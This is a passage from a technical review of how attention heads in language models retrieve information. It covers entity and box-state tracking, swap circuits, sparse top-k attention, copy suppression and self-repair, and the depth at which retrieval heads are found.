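Dilution is part of the reason. If the current value scores 1 higher than each old value, it gets 73% of their combined weight when there is one old value, but only 35% when there are five. The current value still has the largest single weight, so dilution alone should not make an old value the top answer. An old value would have to outscore the current one, which can happen because the position encoding does not always favour the more recent of two mentions.

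Guo and colleagues tested whether attention caused these errors by raising the scores of the current value and lowering those of the old ones in selected heads. Accuracy rose from 42% to 89% in Llama 3.1 8B. The method requires knowing in advance which value is current, so it is more useful as a test than as a remedy. A cruder version that applied the same adjustment to every text corrected only 13 of 491 such errors in Qwen2.5 14B. *Lost with a Map* (2026) reports a compatible result for errors in conversations, where hiding the outdated mention corrected more answers than hiding random or unrelated text.

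It is less clear which old value models return. The models that Guo and colleagues tested tended to return the most recent one, but *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) found a bias towards the first value across 39 models.

### The box task

*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) introduces a test with more complicated changes. Each text describes the contents of seven boxes and then up to 12 operations that put objects into boxes, take them out or move them. A shortened example is "Box 1 contains the key. Box 2 contains the apple. Box 3 contains the coin. Move the key into Box 2. Remove the coin from Box 3. Box 2 contains", which the model should complete with "the apple and the key".

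Many boxes never change, so a model can answer questions about them by copying the initial description. This can make overall accuracy misleading, as Kim and Schuster found when they reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Li, Nye and Andreas. A probe in that experiment identified the contents of about 75% of beakers. It was right 86.8% of the time when a beaker was empty or had its original contents, but only 3.1% of the time otherwise. Kim and Schuster therefore scored changed boxes separately in the box task. On these, GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the initial contents, but GPT-3.5 was still right in over a quarter of cases after seven changes to the same box.

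In a harder version, some operations have the form "Move contents of Box 1 to Box 3". After such a move, no sentence mentions the objects together with their new box, so the model cannot find them by looking for "Box 3". GPT-3.5 could answer some of these questions, but its accuracy fell quickly towards informed guessing as the number of operations grew.

### One box at a time

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether CodeLlama 13B keeps a record of every box's contents and updates it while reading. They trained two kinds of linear probe on the residual stream at the last token before the answer. One predicted which box each object was in. The other predicted only whether an object was in the box that the question asked about.

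For objects mentioned in the text, the probes for all boxes were right less than 30% of the time (chance is about 12%). The probes for the box in question were right nearly 90% of the time (chance is 50%). The last token also gave better results than the other positions the researchers tried, including the full stop after the last operation. The model therefore seems to assemble one box's contents once the text has identified the box in question.

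The model also seems to apply the operations in parallel. If it applied them one after another across its layers, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to read in lower layers and its final contents in higher ones. Tang and colleagues found no such progression.

Parallel gathering often works because many of these questions don't depend on the order of events. Suppose Box 1 starts with a peach, and later a watch is put into it and an apple is moved there. A model can answer correctly by collecting every object placed in Box 1 and leaving out any that were removed.

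The evidence against a running record has limits. Linear probes can miss information that the model stores nonlinearly or spreads over several positions. The models also did the task poorly in this setting. Llama 3.1 70B, which gave similar probe results, named a changed box's exact contents only 26% to 56% of the time, depending on the number of changes. With two worked examples in the prompt, it was right 57% to 91% of the time, and a record might be easier to find then.

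### Adding and removing objects

CodeLlama processes "Put the watch into Box 1" largely with the same four-group circuit that finds objects when nothing changes. Tang and colleagues traced one circuit for the original objects and another for added ones. The circuits shared many heads in the two groups closest to the answer. The groups that first connect an object to its box had few heads in common but could stand in for each other. Both circuits also used the same directions of the residual stream to pass on the order of mention.

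Removal works differently. Tang and colleagues compared objects' logits when the text did and didn't include a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". The sentence raised the logits of most objects in the text, but raised the jar's much less, so the jar became less likely relative to the others. The effect was weaker but still present when the question was about a different box.

The researchers then trained probes to detect whether a given object had left a given box. They could read this information at both the object and the box label in the removal sentence. When they erased it at the object, the model named the object again. Erasing it at the box label had no such effect. The signal the model uses therefore works like a tag on the word "jar" that means "removed" but doesn't specify which box it was removed from.

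This shortcut causes no errors in the original task, because each object occurs in only one box, so a jar that has left Box 2 is not in any other box either. Tang and colleagues predicted that the tag would cause errors in three situations that the original task leaves out, and wrote 300 texts for each. The table shows how often the model wrongly left the object out, and how often erasing the tag in a single layer restored it.

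| Situation | CodeLlama 13B: left out | Repaired | Llama 3.1 70B: left out | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1, then puts it into Box 0 | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The second situation is the best test. In the first, a reader might wonder whether the text had named the wrong box. In the third, the model has to account for the order of the two operations, and erasing the tag doesn't help with that. Llama also made so few errors there that its repair rate means little. The repair rates are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer worked best.

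Moving an object seems to combine the two mechanisms, putting a removal tag on the object and linking it to its destination. Models can name moved objects correctly, so the new link must sometimes outweigh the tag, which would otherwise suppress the object in its new box as well. Tang and colleagues did not find the heads that read the tag. When they patched in a removal sentence from another text, the model removed the object at the corresponding place in its own text only about 15% of the time, so the tag does not mainly work through order of mention.

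### Swapping two boxes

Oh and Demberg (2026) studied an operation that names no objects in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. For example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then swaps the items of Box S and Box R and asks what Box R contains. A model could update both bindings when it reads the swap, or it could keep the original bindings and look up the object originally in Box S once the question mentions Box R.

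In terms of binding IDs, the second method changes the identifier in the query. If the pairs have identifiers 0, 1 and 2, the swap exchanges 0 and 1 and leaves 2 unchanged. To answer a question about Box R, the model starts with identifier 0, changes it to 1, and retrieves the object that has had identifier 1 from the start.

Patching in Gemma 2 9B gave evidence that the model uses this method. Information about the boxes reached the answer through the swap sentence and the question, while information about the sock went directly from its original mention to the final token in later layers. If the model had rewritten the boxes' contents during the swap, information about the sock should also have passed through the later mentions of the boxes.

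Oh and Demberg used path patching to identify a circuit of 38 of the model's 672 heads. When they replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages, the circuit gave the correct object the highest logit among the candidates 89% of the time. The full model scored 100%, and random sets of 38 heads scored 34%, about chance for three objects. A group of 17 heads in the circuit appears to act as the pointer, as in a lookback.

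To test these heads, the researchers took their attention patterns from a second text, in which the answer was in the first pair instead of the second. They applied these patterns to the original text, where the first pair contained the rabbit. This raised the logit of "rabbit" by 6.79. In a control, the second text had different objects but its answer was in the same place as before. Applying its patterns to the original text raised the logit of its answer, "egg", by only 0.26. The control is fairly easy to pass, since "egg" does not occur in the original text and attention weights carry no content. The increase for "rabbit" is stronger evidence that these heads influence which position the model retrieves from.

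### Gemma and Llama differ in the match

If these heads compare identifiers, changing the identifier in the query should redirect their attention to another box, and so should exchanging the identifiers in the keys. Making both changes together should restore the original match. In four models, Oh and Demberg tried each change alone and then both together. They had estimated the identifiers by averaging queries and keys over 100 texts. The table shows how much each test multiplied the ratio of attention on the other box and its object to attention on the original box and object. These factors are converted from average changes in the logarithm of the ratio.

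| Model | Query only | Keys only | Both | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14 | 8.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

Gemma 2 9B behaves as expected if attention depends on a match between identifiers, although changing the query moved the largest share of attention to the other identifier in only 47% of cases. Gemma 3 12B shows the same pattern, but so faintly that it is weak evidence. In the Llama models, changing the keys redirects attention, but changing the query has little effect or the wrong effect, and changing both does not restore the match.

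Llama's queries must still contain something that responds to the identifier, because a key affects the attention score only through its dot product with the query. Oh and Demberg's method assumes that an identifier is a fixed direction that they can add or subtract, but Llama's queries may encode it another way. Llama 3.2 3B also answered only 71% of the questions correctly, though the results were nearly the same when they analysed only the questions it got right.

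### Several changes in a row

Redirecting one query is enough for one swap, but the result of two swaps can depend on their order. If the text swaps R with S and then S with T, a model can find what Box R contains by working backwards. The later swap does not involve R, and the earlier one gave R the contents of S, so the answer is the sock. If the swaps happen in the opposite order, the later one gave R the contents of S, and the earlier one had given S the contents of T, so the answer is the toy. Each step needs the result of the one before it, as in a chain of lookups, and gathering every relevant mention at once would not distinguish the two orders.

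Oh and Demberg's results still held in Gemma 2 9B with five boxes and a second swap as a distraction. Oh and Demberg did not test longer chains of relevant swaps.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to handle such chains. Each text was a sequence of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, and the model had to output the resulting order after each one. Most of the experiments used Pythia 160M, which has 12 layers. These models compute a state at every position, because training required it, but they don't simulate one step per layer, which would take about 100 layers.

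Instead, they appear to combine neighbouring rearrangements into larger ones. The first layer merges pairs, the second merges those into groups of four, and so on, so that layer l covers

2^l rearrangements

and seven layers are enough for 128. What the model stores along the way is the combined effect of a stretch of text, which no single token states. Li and colleagues inferred this from probes, which could read the state after exponentially longer sequences in higher layers, and from patching, which showed the same growth. Some models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used the same merging method for the rest. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step simulation in either group.

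The box texts seem to encourage a different method. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because the texts name the objects, so a model can often answer by finding the right mention. In Li and colleagues' task, a rearrangement is a code such as 42315, and no earlier token contains the answer. Their models also received feedback on the state at every step, whereas ordinary text rarely gives the state of everything it describes.

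The kind of change also matters for the strongest models. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) compares variables that never change, variables that receive new values, variables that change by a stated amount, and variables that swap values. Four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did well on the first two kinds but fell to chance on the other two when the texts reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. We would expect this from models that rely on lookup. When a variable receives a new value, the text states that value, so the model only has to find the latest mention. After a swap or a change by a stated amount, the current value may never appear beside the variable's name.

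Written reasoning does not always solve the problem. Guo and colleagues gave models warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations and asked about the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of Opus's responses hit the length limit. Both answered all 40 correctly when they received the final state directly.

### Telling a lookup from a maintained world state

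A model that keeps an up-to-date record of the world should have that record before the question appears. One can test this by patching the residual stream just after the last change and then asking about each box. If the stream contains a complete record, every answer should match the patched-in state. Oh and Demberg tried this at the full stop after the swap. The patch affected only the answer about one box, which suggests that the stream there contained information about the swap but not its full result.

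A similar experiment found more evidence that the model keeps a record of earlier changes. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 texts with two swaps. They replaced the residual stream at the second swap, from layer 8 upwards, with the stream from a text in which the first swap was different. The model's answers about the objects' locations shifted towards the other text's outcome in 28% to 59% of cases, compared with 13% to 39% for a control edit. The model still reported the first swap of its own text correctly every time. The stream at the second swap must therefore have contained some effect of the first, which a pure lookup at question time would not need. The evidence is modest because the two ranges overlap, and it comes from one model.

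A stricter test could use attention knockout to stop tokens after the last operation from attending to anything before that operation, including the initial description. A model that maintains a record would still answer correctly, but one that fetches objects from their first mention would fail. A model may also do both, keeping a rough record that it can check against the text. When Dai and Fan let Gemma reason in writing before answering, it reread the list of swaps and undid their edit's effect in 38 of 39 cases.

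## What does the retrieved value contain, and is one enough?

A head that attends to the right position must also retrieve useful content from it. The heads described in earlier sections retrieve three kinds.

| Content | Example | Does it depend on other words in the text? |
|---|---|---|
| The identity of a token | An induction head retrieves "cat" and raises its logit | No |
| A pointer for a later head | A lookback retrieves the order tag of a drink, which then leads to the drink | Yes |
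| An attribute that lower layers computed at that position | A head retrieves "basketball" from the end of "Michael Jordan" | Usually |

The residual stream at a word can contain all three kinds, and a head's OV circuit determines which it passes on. The kinds also differ in how later components use them. For example, a previous-token head copies a token's identity, which an induction head then uses as a key.

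In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) directly tested whether some heads retrieve a token's identity. They used sentences that mention one person once and another twice, such as "Mary and John were out shopping, and John handed a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Early in training, Pythia models tend to give "John" a higher probability than "Mary". The researchers selected heads that contribute to this mistake and replaced their value vectors at the first "John" with vectors from a sentence with a different name in that position. In all four models, the heads' contribution moved away from "John" and towards the substituted name. The values must therefore contain the name itself, not just a signal that some name occurred twice.

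### Values that depend only on the token

A head can retrieve a pointer only if its values depend on context. He, Liu and colleagues removed this dependence from the last third of a model's layers in *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026). In their design, Bank of Values, each of these layers has a table with one row per vocabulary token. The value at a position is the row for the token there, multiplied by a number the layer learns. The layer still computes its queries and keys from the residual stream, so context affects where a head attends but doesn't change the value at each position.

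Before building the tables, He and colleagues compared simpler changes in a 12-layer model with 135 million parameters. They trained every version from scratch with the same amount of computation.

| Source of the values | Layers changed | Loss (bits per byte of text) |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, as usual | None | 0.854 |
| Token embedding | Last 4 | 0.845 |
| Token embedding | Every second layer | 0.849 |
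| Token embedding and residual stream | Last 4 | 0.845 |
| Values from the first layer | Last 4 | 0.849 |
| Values from the first layer | All 12 | 0.872 |

Values from the first layer are also free of context, because that layer reads only the embeddings. Using them in every layer hurt the model, but using them in only the last four layers helped. Once those layers had values from the token embedding, adding the usual values back did not change the loss, and in several layers the learned multiplier on the usual values was almost zero. A learned multiplier alone does not explain the improvement, because applying one to the usual values raised the loss to 0.858.

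In a model with 780 million parameters, the full table lowered the loss from 0.722 to 0.714 and raised the average score on 21 benchmarks from 0.260 to 0.272. Computing the values from the token embedding instead also removes context, but it gave a loss of 0.719 and a score of 0.259, so removing context does not explain the higher benchmark score. He and colleagues suspect that the table helped partly by saving computation, which let the model train on more text for the same budget. But the table model also did better on 16 of the 21 benchmarks when both models trained on 100 billion tokens, so saved computation cannot be the whole reason. The table also gives each token its own parameters in each of these layers.

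Such values suit heads that copy tokens. An induction head's key at "cat" has to contain the previous token, "red", but its value needs to contain only "cat". A value taken from the residual stream also contains everything that lower layers have added at that position, while a table provides "cat" alone.

A head that retrieves an athlete's sport could not work this way, because the row for "Jordan" is the same for the basketball player and the country. The model would have to extract the sport in a lower layer. A head could still use the table for more than literal copying. For example, the row for "France" could contain "Paris", because that association depends only on the token.

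This link to retrieval is an inference. He and colleagues leave the mechanism open and do not identify which heads in their models copy tokens. Both models were small and were trained with these values from the start, so they may have learned to do context-dependent retrieval in lower layers. The results do not show that heads in the last third of an ordinary model ignore context. However, the lookbacks in Llama 3 70B are consistent with the inference, since they retrieve the pointer in lower layers than the word.

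### Keeping only the top positions

If a head looks up a single value, discarding all other positions should do little harm. Many researchers have tried something like this to save computation. For each query, they keep only the k positions with the highest scores and apply the softmax to those.

The strictest version lets each head attend to only one position at a time. *Learning Hard Retrieval Decoder Attention for Transformers* (2020) applied this restriction to a trained translation model. Restricting the decoder, which writes the translation, lowered BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, by 1.21 points. Restricting self-attention in the encoder, which reads the original sentence, was much more harmful. A head that combines information from a whole sentence presumably needs more than one value.

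*Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (Synk, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of values of k in a version of Llama 3 8B trained on long texts. The table shows the model's scores on RULER, the set of long-context tasks also used to compare wide and narrow heads.

| Positions kept per head | 8,192 tokens | 32,768 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.6 | 68.0 | 64.8 |
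| 8 | 83.1 | 84.9 | 61.3 |
| 32 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 65.9 |
| 128 | 87.2 | 85.2 | 73.6 |
| 2,048 | 89.4 | 84.5 | 64.6 |
| All | 90.3 | 85.0 | 75.2 |

At 32,768 tokens, two positions per head were enough for 80% of the full score, and eight were enough for nearly all of it. The scores at 131,072 tokens are too erratic to show a clear trend.

Tasks varied widely around this average. One position per head was enough to find a single hidden sentence, even in a text of a million tokens. To reach 95% of its normal performance, the model needed 0.11% of the positions for following chains of variables, 0.23% for answering questions, and 8.87% for counting words. No single position contains the number of times a word occurs, so a lookup cannot return it. In *MagicPIG* (2024), top-k attention likewise preserved accuracy on finding hidden sentences but severely reduced it on finding the most common words.

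In *The Sparse Frontier* (2025), performance on questions with a single answer also held up with one twentieth of the usual attention. On tasks that draw on many parts of a text, some methods did worse even with half or a third of the usual attention. Those methods have to estimate which positions matter, so they may sometimes discard the wrong ones.

Other measurements suggest that heads in ordinary models use several positions, but not very many. *HSR-Enhanced Sparse Attention Acceleration* (2024) tested three models with about 4 to 12 billion parameters and found that the models' predictions became noticeably worse only with fewer than 16 positions. *Kascade* (2025) found that 256 positions receive 95% of the attention in almost all layers and heads. *A Preliminary Study on the Promises and Challenges of Native Top-k Sparse Attention* (Xiu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen3 32B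 performed nearly as well with a small fraction of the positions as with full attention.

The number of positions needed also varies between layers. *AxFormer* (2020) improved some models by keeping 30 positions in selected layers, but limiting every layer this way reduced accuracy, especially in the case of the deeper layers. Synk and colleagues got better scores from the same total number of positions by giving later layers a larger share. *Kascade* leaves the first layer unrestricted because attention there is spread more widely.

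### What the top-k tests can establish

A small k limits how many positions each head can read, but a model has many heads. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so even with one position per head, it can retrieve values from up to 1,024 positions for every token it writes. Synk and colleagues also let the model process the long text with full attention and restricted it only during answering, as did Xiu and colleagues when they tested how accurately a method has to select the top positions. By the time the model answered, the residual stream at each position could already contain information from many others.

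The restriction also changes the weights on the positions it keeps, because they have to add up to one again. If a head normally gives a match 9% of its attention and every other position less, keeping only the top position raises the match's weight to 100%. A good result then shows that one value at full weight is enough, but not that the head normally returns only that value.

A bad result can be equally misleading. Suppose a head gives 50% of its attention to a sink, 30% to a match and the rest to hundreds of other positions. With k = 1, the head keeps only the sink and retrieves nothing. With k = 2, the match gets 37.5%, up from 30%. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks are useful because they keep heads from mixing information from too many positions. A fairer test of whether one value is enough would always keep the sink and one other position.

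*Residual-Mass Accounting for Partial-KV Decoding* (2026) tested whether the discarded positions contain anything useful by adding back an estimate of their combined contribution. This improved summaries in 13 of 16 comparisons, but the average gain was only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. On questions about several documents, it helped in 6 of 16 comparisons and lowered the average score by 0.001. These small effects suggest that the top positions provided nearly everything these tasks needed, although a better estimate might have helped more.

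Models can also learn to use fewer positions. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), models with up to 7 billion parameters kept their original loss after further training removed all but about 0.4% of the links between positions. In a text of 1,000 tokens, that would leave each head with about two earlier positions on average. Xiu and colleagues improved top-k performance by fine-tuning a model while it attended to only 1% of positions, which also made its attention sharper. These experiments show that very sparse retrieval can work, but the models may have retrieved information differently before the extra training.

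MLP weights can be read as keys and values, and MLPs also work when restricted to a few keys per token. *Memory-efficient Transformers via Top-k Attention* (2021) kept less than 1% of the MLP keys for each token in a trained question-answering model and found comparable performance without retraining.

### Retrieving a word in order to suppress it

A head that retrieves exactly one word may make that word less likely. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies such a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, counting from zero. After "All's fair in love and", lower layers tend to predict "love" again. The head's query reflects this prediction and matches the earlier "love", and its OV circuit then lowers the logit of "love". This makes "war" more likely, although the head retrieved no information about "war".

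The match is nearly exact. McDougall and colleagues computed, from the weights alone, how strongly a query for each predicted token matches the key of every token in the vocabulary. For 95.7% of tokens, the best match was the token itself. In 84.7% of cases, the token the head attended to was among the ten whose logits it lowered most. This calculation is idealised, since real queries and keys contain other information. In ordinary text, a version of the head that could only suppress copying accounted for 76.9% of the original head's effect on the model's predictions.

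Suppression seems to develop later than copying, which explains why Pythia models prefer "John" early in training in the sentence about Mary and John. In the 160-million-parameter model, the correct name had the higher logit in only 32% of cases after 2,000 training steps, even though the model was getting better at predicting text overall. At that point, the head that later suppresses the repeated name gave it less than 1% of its attention. Dahiya and Blondin inserted the fully trained version of this head into the early model, and did the same in two larger models. This produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training would have brought. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning to reject a word that the models could already retrieve.

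Suppression can also look like factual recall. If a prompt falsely states that the capital of Poland is London, a head that suppresses copying will lower the logit for "London", which makes "Warsaw" more likely even though the head did not retrieve it. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) proposes that some heads credited with factual recall work this way. If so, these heads should also lower the logit for "Warsaw" when the prompt states the capital correctly.

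Opposing contributions extend beyond a few unusual heads. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) divided the predicted token's logit into contributions from single MLP neurons and single dimensions of attention heads. Across 18 models, the contributions that lowered this logit typically added up to seven times the net result, so those that raised it must have added up to about eight times. Oskin argues that most of the opposition comes from components that carry and organise information between layers, not from rival answers.

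A prediction can still need only a few components. In a model built like GPT-2 Small, eight of these neurons and dimensions were enough to produce the same token when Oskin set all the others at that position to zero. Eight chosen at random were never enough in 115 predictions. This is fairly good evidence that the final step is compact, but it doesn't show that eight heads each looked up the answer, because the eight components can include MLP neurons.

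### Why removing the answer may change little

If several heads retrieve the same word and others suppress it, ablating one of them can have little effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes cases in which a later attention layer appears to take over when researchers ablate an earlier one. The best-known example involves three heads in GPT-2 Small that copy "Mary" in sentences like the one above. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the logit of "Mary" is normally 2.57 higher than the logit of "John", and that ablating all three heads changed this difference by only 0.28. Eight backup heads made up for most of the loss.

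Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring how much more a head matters once the main heads are removed. This method ranks a randomly chosen known backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they removed the three main heads but held the selected backups at their original outputs, the preference for "Mary" fell sharply, so the backups' outputs must otherwise change when the main heads are removed.

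Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up for the other 0.3. They found this self-repair in many models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Perhaps 30% of it came from the rescaling of the residual stream before the output, because removing a head's output often makes the stream smaller, and the rescaling then amplifies everything that remains.

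Copy suppression can produce self-repair without any backup heads. Suppose two heads each add 2.5 to the logit of "Mary", and a third head subtracts 40% of what they add. The total is 5 − 2 = 3. Without one of the copying heads, it is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. The logit falls by 1.5 instead of 2.5 because the third head now subtracts less. McDougall and colleagues estimate that two suppressing heads account for 39% of the self-repair after ablation of the three main heads in GPT-2 Small.

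Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensation works like this. They asked four models whether statements were true and found that one or two MLP neurons carried over half of the signal for the answer. Instead of deleting this signal, they reduced it in steps and measured the contribution of other components, which mostly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

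Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone, and −1 when it is reversed. E is a component's contribution to the correct answer, "own" is the part that does not depend on the signal, and γ is the component's response to the signal. As λ fell, the contribution of a backup that switched on only after a failure would stay level at first and then rise. Of 81 components, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those had a negative γ, so they opposed it. The researchers chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so other components may show a different balance.

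Under this formula, a component can also look like a dormant backup even when it is active. If "own" is 2 and γ is −2, its contribution is 0 in the intact model and 2 once the signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues applied the same method to GPT-2 Small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, and all seven opposed the copying heads. The other three may compensate differently. McDougall and colleagues found that backup heads use a different mechanism from copy suppression.

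The two studies disagree about the effect of rescaling. Ahmad and colleagues found that it accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. Their method swaps a signal for its opposite, so it may not shrink the residual stream the way removing a head does.

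## Are the sharp heads really in the upper layers?

Most of the lookups described so far depend on something that lower layers have written, such as a copied token, a fact or an order tag. These lookups can't happen in the first layer, but they don't have to be in the upper half of a model, let alone the final quarter. In a 32-layer model, a few layers of preparation might be enough.

The percentages below are each layer's number, counting from one, divided by the total number of layers. The upper layers are those above 50%, and the final layers are those above 75%. Relative depth seems a reasonable measure because *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) finds that layers at the same relative depth correspond best when a linear map translates one model's layers into those of a deeper model.

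### An early survey of BERT

Ramsauer and colleagues sorted the heads of BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in missing words. BERT has no causal mask, so every position can attend to the whole text. For each head, they counted how many positions it takes to reach 90% of the attention weight, took the median over many texts, and compared it with the length of the text.

| Positions needed in a text of 512 tokens | Where such heads are common |
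|---|---|
| More than 256 | First layer |
| 65 to 256 | Layers 3 to 5 |
| 17 to 64 | Last layers |
| 16 or fewer | Layers 6 to 8 |

The sharpest heads were therefore most common in and just above the middle of the model, not at the top. Ramsauer and colleagues suspect that the medium-sized groups in the last layers collect the information BERT needs for its task. They also suggest replacing the heads in the first layer with fixed bell-shaped weights that ignore the text's content, because those heads average so broadly.

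Even the sharpest class is a loose standard for a lookup because it includes any head that divides its attention equally among 16 positions. Some heads in this class may also be attending to sinks.

Ramsauer and colleagues trained a smaller BERT in which many middle-layer heads became sharp after 9,000 to 10,000 of 1.45 million training steps and hardly changed afterwards. The loss dropped steeply at the same time, much as it does when induction heads form. The researchers did not test whether the sharp heads caused the drop, and they say the change may be a harmful artefact.

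### Sharp heads that retrieve nothing

*Sparse Growing Transformer* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed three newer models: Qwen3 0.6B, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B. It measured the entropy of the last token's attention and divided it by the logarithm of the text's length, giving a score between 0 and 1. In a text of 3,000 tokens, a head that attends equally to 55 positions scores 0.5, and a score of 0.06 corresponds to between one and two positions.

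The average entropy of each layer followed the same curve in all three models on 11 tasks. It fell steeply in the first layers, rose and fell again in the middle ones, then rose once more in the deep layers before a final drop near the output. Attention evidently doesn't just get sharper with depth. The two Qwen3 models, which have the same number of layers and heads, had very similar patterns head by head, while Llama's pattern was different.

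Three heads in Qwen3 0.6B had an entropy below 0.06 on every task. They were in layers 4, 25 and 28 of 28, so two were in the final quarter. These heads mostly attended to sinks or nearby tokens, so they offer little support for sharp retrieval near the top. Chen and colleagues masked them, and also masked four heads whose entropy was always above 0.5.

| Heads masked | Mathematics (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Finding a hidden item |
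|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 50.5 | 81.0 |
| Three with low entropy | 29.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Two random sets of three | 32.0 and 27.0 | 46.0 and 50.5 | 74.0 and 84.0 |
| Four with high entropy | 7.0 | 18.0 | 69.0 |

Masking the sharpest heads barely affected retrieval. The damage from masking the high-entropy heads is harder to interpret because these heads were all in the first two layers, so masking them disturbed the input to every later layer. Their random control sets contained no heads from the first layer.

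Previous-token heads are also sharp. In *Through the Bottleneck* (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, 2026), the three strongest previous-token heads of a small model put 95% to 97% of their attention on the previous token, while the five induction heads put only 19% to 25% on the token after a match. The texts were short stories, in which induction heads often have nothing useful to copy, so these heads might be much sharper on repeated random tokens. But ranking heads by sharpness on these stories would put those that select by position far above those that select by content.

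*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that sinks emerge in the middle layers, when the first token's residual stream becomes extremely large. Low entropy in those layers may mean that many heads are idle. One remedy is to leave the sinks out of the softmax before measuring sharpness, as Ma and colleagues did when they looked at token matching. This doesn't exclude previous-token heads, so surveying retrieval also requires checking whether the attended position contains the information needed for the prediction.

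### Where the retrieval heads are

The best evidence that the sharp heads are in the upper layers comes from two versions of Qwen3 30B, one for programming and one for reasoning. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, placed the same passage at the start and end of a long document and measured how strongly each of the model's 1,536 heads attended from the second copy to the first. Few heads scored highly, and in both versions almost all of them were in the upper half of the 48 layers. The scores hardly varied between documents.

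Zhou and colleagues let only the 210 highest-scoring heads of the programming model read distant text, and restricted the others to the first four tokens and the most recent 8,192. After brief retraining, the model scored 90.0 on RULER at 32,000 tokens, compared with 89.7 before. The selected heads can therefore do nearly all the long-distance retrieval these tasks require, though the retraining may have shifted some of that work to them.

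Zhou and colleagues suggest that retrieval can happen only once the residual stream at each token is stable and rich in meaning. That is plausible for questions about meaning, but matching two copies of the same passage should require much less prior processing.

High scores did not imply sharp attention. For three of these heads, the table shows how many positions it took to reach about 90% of the attention weight.

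| Layer of the head | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,540 | 10,468 | 9,858 |
| 25 | 13,836 | 24,621 | 39,614 |
| 44 | 55 | 21 | 42 |

Only the head in layer 44 comes close to a dictionary lookup. The head in layer 25 spread its attention over more than a third of the 64,000-token text. The head in layer 3 is an exception to the rule that retrieval heads are in the upper half. Zhou and colleagues chose these heads to illustrate how much heads differ, so we can't tell from the table whether sharpness generally increases with depth.

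Sharpness also depended on the query. Two tokens received 97% of one head's attention when the model had to find a hidden sentence. When the current word was "Galápagos" in a long passage, it took about 8,000 tokens, many of them related in meaning, to make up 90% of the attention.

In the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models that Yin and Steinhardt compared, however, induction heads were generally in the early to middle layers, with function vector heads slightly deeper. Induction heads should do well on Zhou and colleagues' test, because it gives higher scores to heads that attend to an earlier copy of the same text. So induction heads may be higher up in Qwen3, or the heads that work over tens of thousands of tokens may be a separate group in later layers. Applying both tests to the same model would help decide between these explanations.

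In Llama 3.1 8B, the 16 heads that Ma and colleagues selected are spread from 9% to 88% of the model's depth. Nine are in the upper half and four in the final quarter, which is about what we would expect if depth made no difference. The two highest-ranked heads are in the third layer. A different selection method, designed for an AI agent's memory, yielded five heads in the same model, all just below the middle. Only one of them was among the 16. Findings about depth therefore differ partly because researchers use different criteria for what counts as a retrieval head.

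Retrieval may happen in later layers when the question and the relevant text share few words. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) scores heads by how much they contribute to the answer's logit on NoLiMa, a benchmark that minimizes such shared words. In Gemma 3 27B and the Qwen3 models, the heads that contributed most were concentrated in the late layers, while Wu and colleagues' token-copying score also picked out heads in the early and middle layers. In Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 3.1 32B, the heads that contributed most were more widely spread.

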